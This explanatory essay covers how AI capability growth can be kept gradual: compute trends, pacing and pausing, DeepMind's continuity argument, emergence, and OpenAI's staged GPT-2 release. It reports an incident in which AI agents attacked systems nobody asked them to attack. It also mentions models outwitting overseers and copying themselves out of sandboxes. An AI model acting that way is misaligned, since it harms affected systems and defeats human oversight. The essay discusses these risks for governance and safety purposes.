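# Keeping AI capability growth gradual: methods for avoiding sudden leaps

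## What gradual progress means and what can be adjusted to get it

Companies that develop general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) release a more capable model every few months. Capability is what a model can do, which researchers measure with tests or by the length of the tasks it can complete. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Keeping capability growth gradual means influencing how much each model improves on the last and how soon it follows, so that no new model is far more capable than what people have already tested, used and prepared for. Developers can do this directly because they decide how large a training run to start, when to test and who gets access. Governments can set rules for those decisions.

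The steps have been coming faster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, where it used to double every seven. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts its own best model at about four minutes of human work in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have since signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recounts. (The AI Futures Project is a research group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy for it.)

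### What goes into a more capable model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names computing power (compute), algorithmic advances and data as three drivers of frontier progress. A finer division is more useful for adjusting the pace, because a company can reduce some of these inputs and leave others alone.

- **Training compute** is the arithmetic that goes into making the model itself, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For frontier language models it has been growing about fivefold a year, by the count in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).
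- **Experiment compute** goes into trying out new methods, many of which never reach a finished model.
- **Data** is what the model trains on: text, code, images, and also material that other models generate.
- **Human labour** is the work of the researchers and engineers who choose experiments, run them and interpret the results.
- **AI labour** is the part of that same work that models now do. It needs compute of its own, since every automated researcher is a running model.

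Researchers often fold these inputs into one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute yields with the algorithms and data available at the time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it as how much more compute the original transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend, would need to match a newer one. If a company doubles its training compute and also finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. Epoch AI calls this picture oversimplified because it assumes that a better method multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale.

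Software improvements add a lot to effective compute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a set level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that raw training compute has grown around 4.5 times a year since 2010. Multiplying the two rates gives about 13, which is consistent with the second paper's statement that effective compute from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) rises more than tenfold a year. Including improvements made after pretraining, it puts the increase at more than thirtyfold. At these rates, a company that kept its training runs the same size would still increase its effective compute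 almost threefold a year through better pretraining methods alone.

### Four senses of "gradual"

People who call for gradual progress may want capability to rise slowly in calendar time, or to rise smoothly with inputs, so that a modest increase in effective compute never brings an outsized gain. Or they may want a small gap between one model and the next, or between the models a company uses internally and the models the public has.

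The same progress over a year can come in one large jump or several smaller ones. In an invented example, each doubling of effective compute adds 10 points to a test score, and a company's best model scores 20 in January. By December the company has raised effective compute 64-fold, which is six doublings, and its newest model scores 80. It could have got there in a single training run. It could also have trained three models, in April, August and December, each with four times the effective compute of the one before (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). Those models would have scored 40, 60 and 80.

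The two routes are equally fast, since both take one year and end at the same score. Both are also smooth in relation to inputs, since each doubling adds 10 points. But on the single-run route, the staff go from a model scoring 20 to one scoring 80 with nothing in between to examine, while on the other they never face a step of more than 20 points. Stretching the single run over six years would slow progress to an average of 10 points a year, but the step would still be 60 points.

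Suppose the company takes the three-step route but keeps the April and August models to itself. From August to December, its researchers work with a model scoring 60 while the public has one scoring 20. In December the public gets the whole 60-point rise at once, although the company itself got there in three steps.

Smoothness differs from the other senses because nobody can simply choose it. If the August model had scored 75 instead of 60, the company would have seen a jump, meaning a gain much larger than the earlier trend in inputs predicts. The 64-fold run was large but contained no jump, because anyone who knew the inputs could have forecast the score. Limits on inputs keep steps small only where capability follows inputs fairly closely. Shah and colleagues base their safety plan on that assumption, which they call approximate continuity, and note that it doesn't limit how fast progress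 may go in calendar time.

### Recursive self-improvement

The calendar speed of AI progress could change a great deal even if progress stays smooth, because AI models can do some of the work of building new models. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. For example, a company trains a model that can write code and run experiments, then uses many copies of it to research the next model. The company can then try more ideas each week than its staff could alone. Some of the ideas raise software efficiency, so the next training run produces a more capable model with the same compute. That model can do more of the research, or harder parts of it, and the cycle repeats.

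Suppose, as an invented example, that software efficiency doubles every eight months when only humans do the research. If one model shortens the next doubling to six months and its successor shortens the one after to four, three doublings take 18 months instead of 24, though each still produces the same gain on the test. Two things work against this cycle. Experiments need compute however quickly a model writes the code for them, and the easiest improvements tend to be found early. Shah and colleagues nonetheless consider it plausible that automated research sets off a runaway feedback loop, leaving very little calendar time to notice problems and respond.

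How much of this is already happening depends on the definition. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote that it had not reached that point. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead describes a broad spectrum. It runs from using models to write data-filtering code, which companies have done for years, to models building successor after successor without human intervention or understanding. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his description at length.

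Anthropic's own figures fall between the two. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged. On a fixed exercise in speeding up the training code for a small model, Claude averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Humans still mostly chose what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive course and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude model preferred the November 2025 model's answer to the human's choice 51% of the time, and the April 2026 model's answer 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments where the human had done badly, these results show that the models improved but are weak evidence of whether they now match a researcher's overall judgement. Anthropic argues that progress would still compound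 even if the models never match it, because each person would be directing far more work than before.

### Pacing and pausing

Pacing limits how fast AI capability grows, whereas a pause stops growth for a time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing to go faster when security and resilience are in good shape and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions.

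Pacing AI development overlaps with pausing it. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction, and lists a temporary pause as the first and simplest way to do it. Under one of its proposals, a government could require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving capability. If the minimum for customers were raised to 100%, the rule would become a pause. Some inputs to AI progress would still improve during the pause, since companies could stockpile training data for later and human researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

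People disagree about whether AI development should slow down or stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position. A halt can also leave an overhang, meaning unused room for quick gains once the limit is lifted. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international agreement, and resume slowly only if that attempt fails. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down does not remove the danger and the driver has to stop.

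Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if used well. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, longer than the US lead over China would allow without an agreement. Pacing may be enough for someone who accepts the shorter estimate, but if the longer one is right, a modest slowdown would mostly postpone the problem.

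### Why small steps, and at what cost

The first reason to take small steps is that developers can apply what they learn from each model to the next, as long as the next is not too different. Shah and colleagues argue that if progress is continuous, they can test their safety methods as capabilities improve and correct assumptions that turn out wrong. They can also prepare for the capabilities that might plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave more distant ones for later. How much developers learn from a step depends on the model. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying.

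Small steps also give the people who build safeguards time to catch up. Monitoring, security work and alignment research all take weeks or months, so calendar time matters as well as the size of the step. Amodei points to an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that is equally misaligned could take over machines across the whole internet.

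Finally, institutions need time to adapt, and they are even slower. Leicht observes that legislating becomes difficult if passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models, and that quarterly reports provide weak oversight if a great deal can go wrong between two of them. He adds that even people who dislike regulation have a reason to want a moderate pace, since it might prevent the drastic crackdown on the industry that could follow if progress alarmed politicians. The gap between internal and released models matters especially for legislators and the public, because they can hardly respond to capabilities they have not seen.

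However, if AI speeds up medicine and economic growth, slowing it would delay cures and growth. Amodei, who favours pacing, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

Slowing down could also let rival companies or countries catch up. The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China in raw capability at about four to eight months, but estimated that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much Chinese progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that this makes pacing feasible. Both arguments concern a whole country slowing down, and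 a company that slows down alone has no such protection against its domestic competitors.

### The levers

Leicht sorts pacing methods into limits on inputs, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress itself. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes unconditional pacing, which applies the same restriction throughout, from conditional pacing, which applies only when, for example, a risk assessment or capability test shows it is needed.

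A waiting period, also called a deployment lag, means that models must reach a certain age before they may work on capability research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish it from a freeze, which bars models above a fixed capability level from that work for as long as the freeze lasts. Compute share is how a company divides the computing power it already has. In an illustration from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and moves most of the difference to serving customers. Choice of algorithms means accepting a less efficient design because it is safer, such as one without long chains of reasoning that humans cannot interpret. Conditions for proceeding can take the form of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system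 is safe enough for a stated use.

| Lever | What the developer or regulator sets | Input or interval it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training run | How far a new run may exceed the last one | Training compute, and with it the gap between successive models |
| Testing interval | How much effective compute or time may pass between rounds of tests | The stretch of growth that nobody has yet tested |
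| Release stage | Which users get which version or feature, and when | The gap between internal and public capability |
| Waiting period | How old a model must be before it may help to improve later ones | AI labour, and the time between one model and its effect on the next |
| Compute share | What fraction of a company's compute may go to capability research | Experiment compute, training compute and the compute that runs AI labour |
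| Choice of algorithms | Which designs and training methods the company uses | Software efficiency |
| Conditions for proceeding | What evidence of safety the company must produce | The time before the next training run, internal use or release |

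## Google DeepMind's argument that capability grows without large jumps

In their April 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their safety plan on approximate continuity, one of the paper's five core assumptions. They expect the general capabilities of AI models to "scale fairly smoothly and predictably" as compute, research effort and data grow, without "large discontinuous 'jumps'" relative to those inputs.

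The continuity assumption allows for a sudden leap in calendar time if the inputs to AI development leap too. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance of such a leap once models do machine-learning research at expert level. Research by AI models counts as R&D effort, which is one of those inputs, so the assumption could hold even if a company's best model became far more capable within a month. They argue that AI would also have to do much of the safety planning and monitoring, so that the effort spent on preparing for a leap grows along with it. If AI speeds up capability research much more than safety research, continuity won't give developers enough time.

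If capability grows without large jumps, a developer can test safety methods on today's models and prepare for the next ones. For example, it can improve its detection of misuse before models become good at hacking, and harden the isolated environments it runs them in before they can copy themselves out. If large jumps were possible, it would have to guard against any capability at any time, which Shah and colleagues consider economically infeasible.

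Google DeepMind's argument allows for some sudden gains, provided they don't take a model from complete inability to reliable success in one step, are rare enough to deal with one by one, and are each confined to a narrow skill. A model that suddenly becomes excellent at one thing will probably still lack something else that a dangerous plan requires.

### The evidence in the 2025 paper

Shah and colleagues give four reasons to expect AI capability to grow without large jumps: such jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying hard to improve, broad measures of AI capability have so far risen smoothly, sudden gains on single tasks are seldom dramatic, and there is no convincing, specific account of how a future jump would happen.

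The claim about technology in general starts from the scale of effort. Thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year go into improving AI, and this work splits into many streams. If progress depends on all of them, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If one can substitute for another, total progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, so lucky leaps average out. Researchers also try the easy ideas first. Shah and colleagues check the claim against a 2021 historical study by Grace and colleagues, which found several technologies that made more than a century's worth of earlier progress in a single jump. But finding them took an extensive search, and Grace judged the base rate of such jumps for AI to be relatively low. Shah and colleagues concede that their argument doesn't cover a shift to a wholly different way of building AI, and they don't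 rule out a new training technique that starts well above the old one.

Google DeepMind cites three papers from 2024 as evidence that broad measures of capability improve smoothly. Owen found that aggregate benchmark scores could be extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Ruan and colleagues found that a single factor behind eight common benchmarks, something like general competence, rises smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of compute. These results are decent evidence for a trend, but an error of 20 points is large for anyone deciding whether the next model will be able to do something dangerous.

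Of the ways a future jump in capability could happen, Shah and colleagues take threshold effects most seriously. For example, a model might suddenly be able to do far more once its reasoning stays coherent for long enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, is a small precedent because it helps only above a certain model size. But averaged over many tasks, scores with chain of thought also improve smoothly with scale, and the threshold is just the point where they overtake scores without it.

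### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The claim about single tasks has been disputed the longest. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which large models had but small ones lacked, and which could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that harsh scoring created much of the effect. Most of the apparent cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, were scored by multiple-choice accuracy or exact match, which give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. When measured with partial credit, performance improved more smoothly and predictably as models grew.

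For example, suppose a task has 10 steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the result. The model then completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. This is 11% at *p* = 0.8 and 60% at *p* = 0.95, so a 15-point gain in reliability per step raises the score by 49 points. When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, however, the score only goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the model could easily score zero on a 100-task test both times. More tasks and more attempts at each would detect the improvement earlier.

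Shah and colleagues admit that better scoring does not settle whether capabilities jump, because someone who needs all 10 steps to work cares about the 60% success rate for the whole sequence. They add that researchers may find the smooth measure only in hindsight, after a jump on the natural measure has surprised them.

Google DeepMind falls back on the size of the gains. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points, and it found only a few in which a model went from chance to above 90%. These included GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task that its designers chose because language models handled it oddly. Training compute had grown about tenfold or more in both cases. When only a few models cover a huge range of compute, rapid but continuous improvement looks like a sudden jump, which is a good reason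 to test at closer intervals of scale.

### Trends in 2025 and 2026

The best-known measure of recent progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. Horizons were around an hour in March 2025, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, whereas *METR time horizons* puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year.

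So the trend has become much steeper, but a steeper trend isn't necessarily a jump. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) reviewed the year's progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had earlier thought very fast progress was plausible, perhaps with horizons of eight hours by that summer. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by reward) and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress sped up somewhat, with the doubling time falling from 185 days in 2024 to about 135, but there were no very large jumps. This comes closer to testing the assumption than METR's trend line does, because it compares big increases in inputs with the progress that followed. METR's chart plots capability against release dates, so a straight line on it could conceal irregular inputs.

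METR has seen some of those inputs at one company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined internal benchmark scores and training compute over eleven weeks. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

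Readers of the assessment disagreed about whether the index shows a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its skill at exploiting software flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos with no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted the same points and found that they fit quite well with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The plots treat Mythos as a larger family of models than Opus, Anthropic's previous top line. If Anthropic used much more compute on Mythos, the assumption predicts a step up, but outsiders would need the compute figures to tell whether it did.

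The blogger nostalgebraist interprets the acceleration differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Since each company sped up only once, both may have gained from the same training method at different times. On this reading, even a major new technique made progress faster without causing a sudden jump in capability.

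The recent gains have also been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This unevenness fits the condition that surprises should be narrow, but it is only partly reassuring because AI research requires a lot of programming and mathematics.

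### A steep rise on one test

Among recent results, those on ARC-AGI-3 are the hardest to reconcile with the view that dramatic gains are rare. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the games. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

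In that setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, and it scored 99.9% for less money. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter and about 70% without it. Faisal (2026) also stresses this difference in *ARC Prize 2026*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

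Some of the most striking gains on this test therefore involved no new training. Shah and colleagues anticipated that a better way of using models could bring larger jumps than most academic studies of scaling show, because those studies keep the surrounding software fixed. If someone outside the developer discovers such a method, every user may suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety. But changes to the setup don't explain all the gains, since scores in the standard setup alone rose by more than 60 points in six months. That rise was abrupt in calendar time, though it came on only one kind of test, and it is unclear whether it was abrupt relative to inputs without knowing how much compute and research went into the models in between.

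### Smooth progress, sudden consequences

Steady growth in capability can still have sudden effects. Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, illustrates this with horses. Engines improved steadily for about two centuries, with little effect on horses for most of that time. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Engines had become good enough to replace a horse, even though there was no leap between those of 1925 and those of 1930.

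His other example is chess. Computers have gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, where the difference *d* between two players' ratings gives the stronger one's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

According to Jones, a grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later would lose 90%. A 90% score corresponds to a lead of 382 Elo points, so at exactly 50 points a year the reversal would take about 15 years instead of ten. The pattern still holds, because a 50-point gain hardly changes the result when one side is far ahead but shifts the expected score by about seven percentage points when the two are near parity.

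The worry for AI is that a system that sometimes outwits its overseers could become one that reliably does so within a few ordinary model releases. Coding agents went from somewhat useful to transforming many programmers' work between February and November 2025, without any obvious break in the underlying progress. The objection also makes bottlenecks less reassuring than Shah and colleagues take them to be. If a dangerous plan needs hacking, persuasion and AI research, and AI research lags behind, the other two abilities will keep improving and will already be strong when it catches up.

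The natural reply is that people can forecast when a threshold will be crossed by measuring the trend. Someone who knew in 2000 that the grandmaster led by 382 points and that computers gained 50 a year could have predicted parity in seven or eight years. Shah and colleagues rely on this kind of forecast when they call for extrapolating capability trends.

How well it works for AI depends on the measurements. The rate of growth seems solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take on METR's tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, which at the current pace would move the forecast date of a threshold by about four months.

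The gap between test tasks and real work could matter much more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. A warning based on benchmark forecasts could therefore come far too early for real research tasks.

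Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new Claude model measured about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), up from about five for its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

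Narrowing such intervals is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

Forecasting when models will cross a threshold also requires knowing where the threshold lies, and for many abilities nobody knows until someone tries. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of off-the-shelf coding agents to make progress in several scientific fields, without giving them any ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more research than the two researchers could review, and the researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked. Some of the results came from a model that had been public for almost two months. "Models could already do this work before we noticed", they write.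 Measuring the trend gives useful warning of thresholds that people have thought to define, but much less warning of other thresholds.

### What would refute the assumption

A model would most clearly refute the assumption if it used only modestly more compute, data and research effort than its predecessor but performed reliably on many unrelated skills where its predecessor had scored near chance. Smaller surprises would also count against the assumption if they came too often for developers to deal with each one. Fast progress in calendar time would not count against it, nor would a leap on a single benchmark or one caused by a change in the test setup.

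Anyone looking for such a jump has to measure inputs separately from results, by counting arithmetic operations, data, researchers' time and the computing power spent on AI labour. Effective compute is unsuitable because it includes software efficiency, which researchers infer from how well models perform. If a new algorithm produced a large leap in capability, they would record it as a large rise in effective compute, and capability would appear to be on trend.

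Whether progress counts as a large jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units, unlike temperature in degrees Celsius, so "big leap" and "small increment" have no fixed meaning. Time horizons have this problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer can partly avoid this problem by choosing the tests and setup before training, publishing a predicted score with a margin of error, and comparing it with the result. Large misses in the same direction across many tests would be hard to reconcile with continuity, though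 a single miss on one test would mean little.

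## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and its policy of releasing early and often

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version of it. Over the next nine months it released three larger versions and studied the risks between releases. Releasing one model in steps like this is called staged release. OpenAI's broader policy since then has been iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable models to learn from each before releasing the next.

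### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It wrote reasonable passages about half the time on familiar topics, though it sometimes described fires burning under water.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people could use GPT-2 to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive or faked social media posts. It therefore withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions (the parameter values that let anyone run and modify a model). OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers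 could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped that fewer would do so at first, leaving more time to discuss the implications of such models.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Named the feared misuses and withheld the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners and published sample outputs from all four sizes |
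| August | 774 million | Reported early findings on credibility and detection |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a model for detecting GPT-2's text |

Each version was two to three times the size of the one before. Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would publish something similar, what misuse it could see, and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged that many groups could already train a model about as capable as the May version. OpenAI reported that by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

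Four research partners studied the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people found generated text credible. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples by hand, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. Cornell later compared three sizes of the model on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the version half its size.

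The other findings were less reassuring. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each. OpenAI thought a detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to work, but its own reached only about 95% on the full model's text. If 100 out of 10,000 posts are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten human posts.

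OpenAI released the full model anyway. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual misuse, though it conceded that it could not see every threat. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so withholding GPT-2 would have achieved little by then. OpenAI completed the stages mainly to give future developers a test case. The case is hard to interpret, because the lack of visible misuse could mean the delay gave people time to prepare or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

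A staged release also works only while the developer keeps control of the model. Stability AI tried one in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, which it first offered only on its own servers. The weights leaked 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. Another weakness is that the developer chooses who gets early access, so testers may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests having a neutral board choose the testers instead.

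### The argument for iterative deployment

After GPT-2, OpenAI mostly offered its language models as a service and kept the weights private. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, describing a planned open language model as the company's first since GPT-2. Keeping the weights private lets OpenAI monitor how people use a model and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

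OpenAI explained its reasons for releasing models step by step in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), and returned to them in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI describes as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The two texts together make roughly this argument:

1. AI progress is continuous, so developers can make the next model safe by learning from the current one.
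2. Real use reveals faults and misuses that theory and laboratory tests miss.
3. People and institutions adapt to AI by experiencing it, and it is better that they do so while the stakes are low.
4. Therefore frequent releases of slightly better models are safer than rare releases of much better ones.

The conclusion also assumes that people can recover from whatever harm a release does, and that releasing a model does not itself bring dangerous models much closer. OpenAI recognised in 2023 that both assumptions could fail. It wrote that deployment might come to do more harm than good, for example by empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race, and that in that case it would change its plans significantly.

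### Miles Brundage's objection

In the 2025 text, OpenAI presents its handling of GPT-2 as an example of an outlook it has abandoned. It argues that someone who expects AGI to arrive in a sudden leap can only practise for it by treating today's models with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, helped plan the GPT-2 release and called this account a rewriting of history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which he said was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He wrote that none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He worried that the new account set up a burden of proof under which people need overwhelming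 evidence of imminent danger to act on a concern and should otherwise "just keep shipping". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's stated fears were about spam, impersonation and disinformation, which don't depend on any view of how AGI will arrive. But OpenAI didn't have the full plan from the start. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it introduced the term "staged release" in May. That August, MIT Technology Review described the staged release as a revised stance.

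OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to Brundage's version. In *Our principles* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect but credits it with leading the company to discover iterative deployment. Mowshowitz defends the worry in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that nobody knew in 2019 what the full model would do and that the purpose of releasing in steps is to find out while it is still possible to stop.

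### Learning and adapting between releases

Iterative deployment relies on capability growing smoothly, as Google DeepMind also assumes, and on the precautions that worked for one model also working for the next. Mowshowitz expects that at some point the precautions will stop working, perhaps just as models become capable enough for the failure to matter. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, and that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a great deal from earlier ones. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

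GPT-2 provides only modest support for the claim that real use reveals faults. Partners with private access produced the findings on credibility and propaganda, and OpenAI did much of the work on detection itself. Public use led to harmless applications, such as a website where anyone could try the model and a tool that completed programmers' code. OpenAI might have learned nearly as much by giving access only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. But ChatGPT has far more users than GPT-2 had, and they probably find faults that testers miss.

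Frequent releases may keep each step small, but they leave researchers and the public hardly enough time to study one model and adapt to it before the next arrives. GPT-2's stages were about three months apart, but in 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, according to its *Release* page. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

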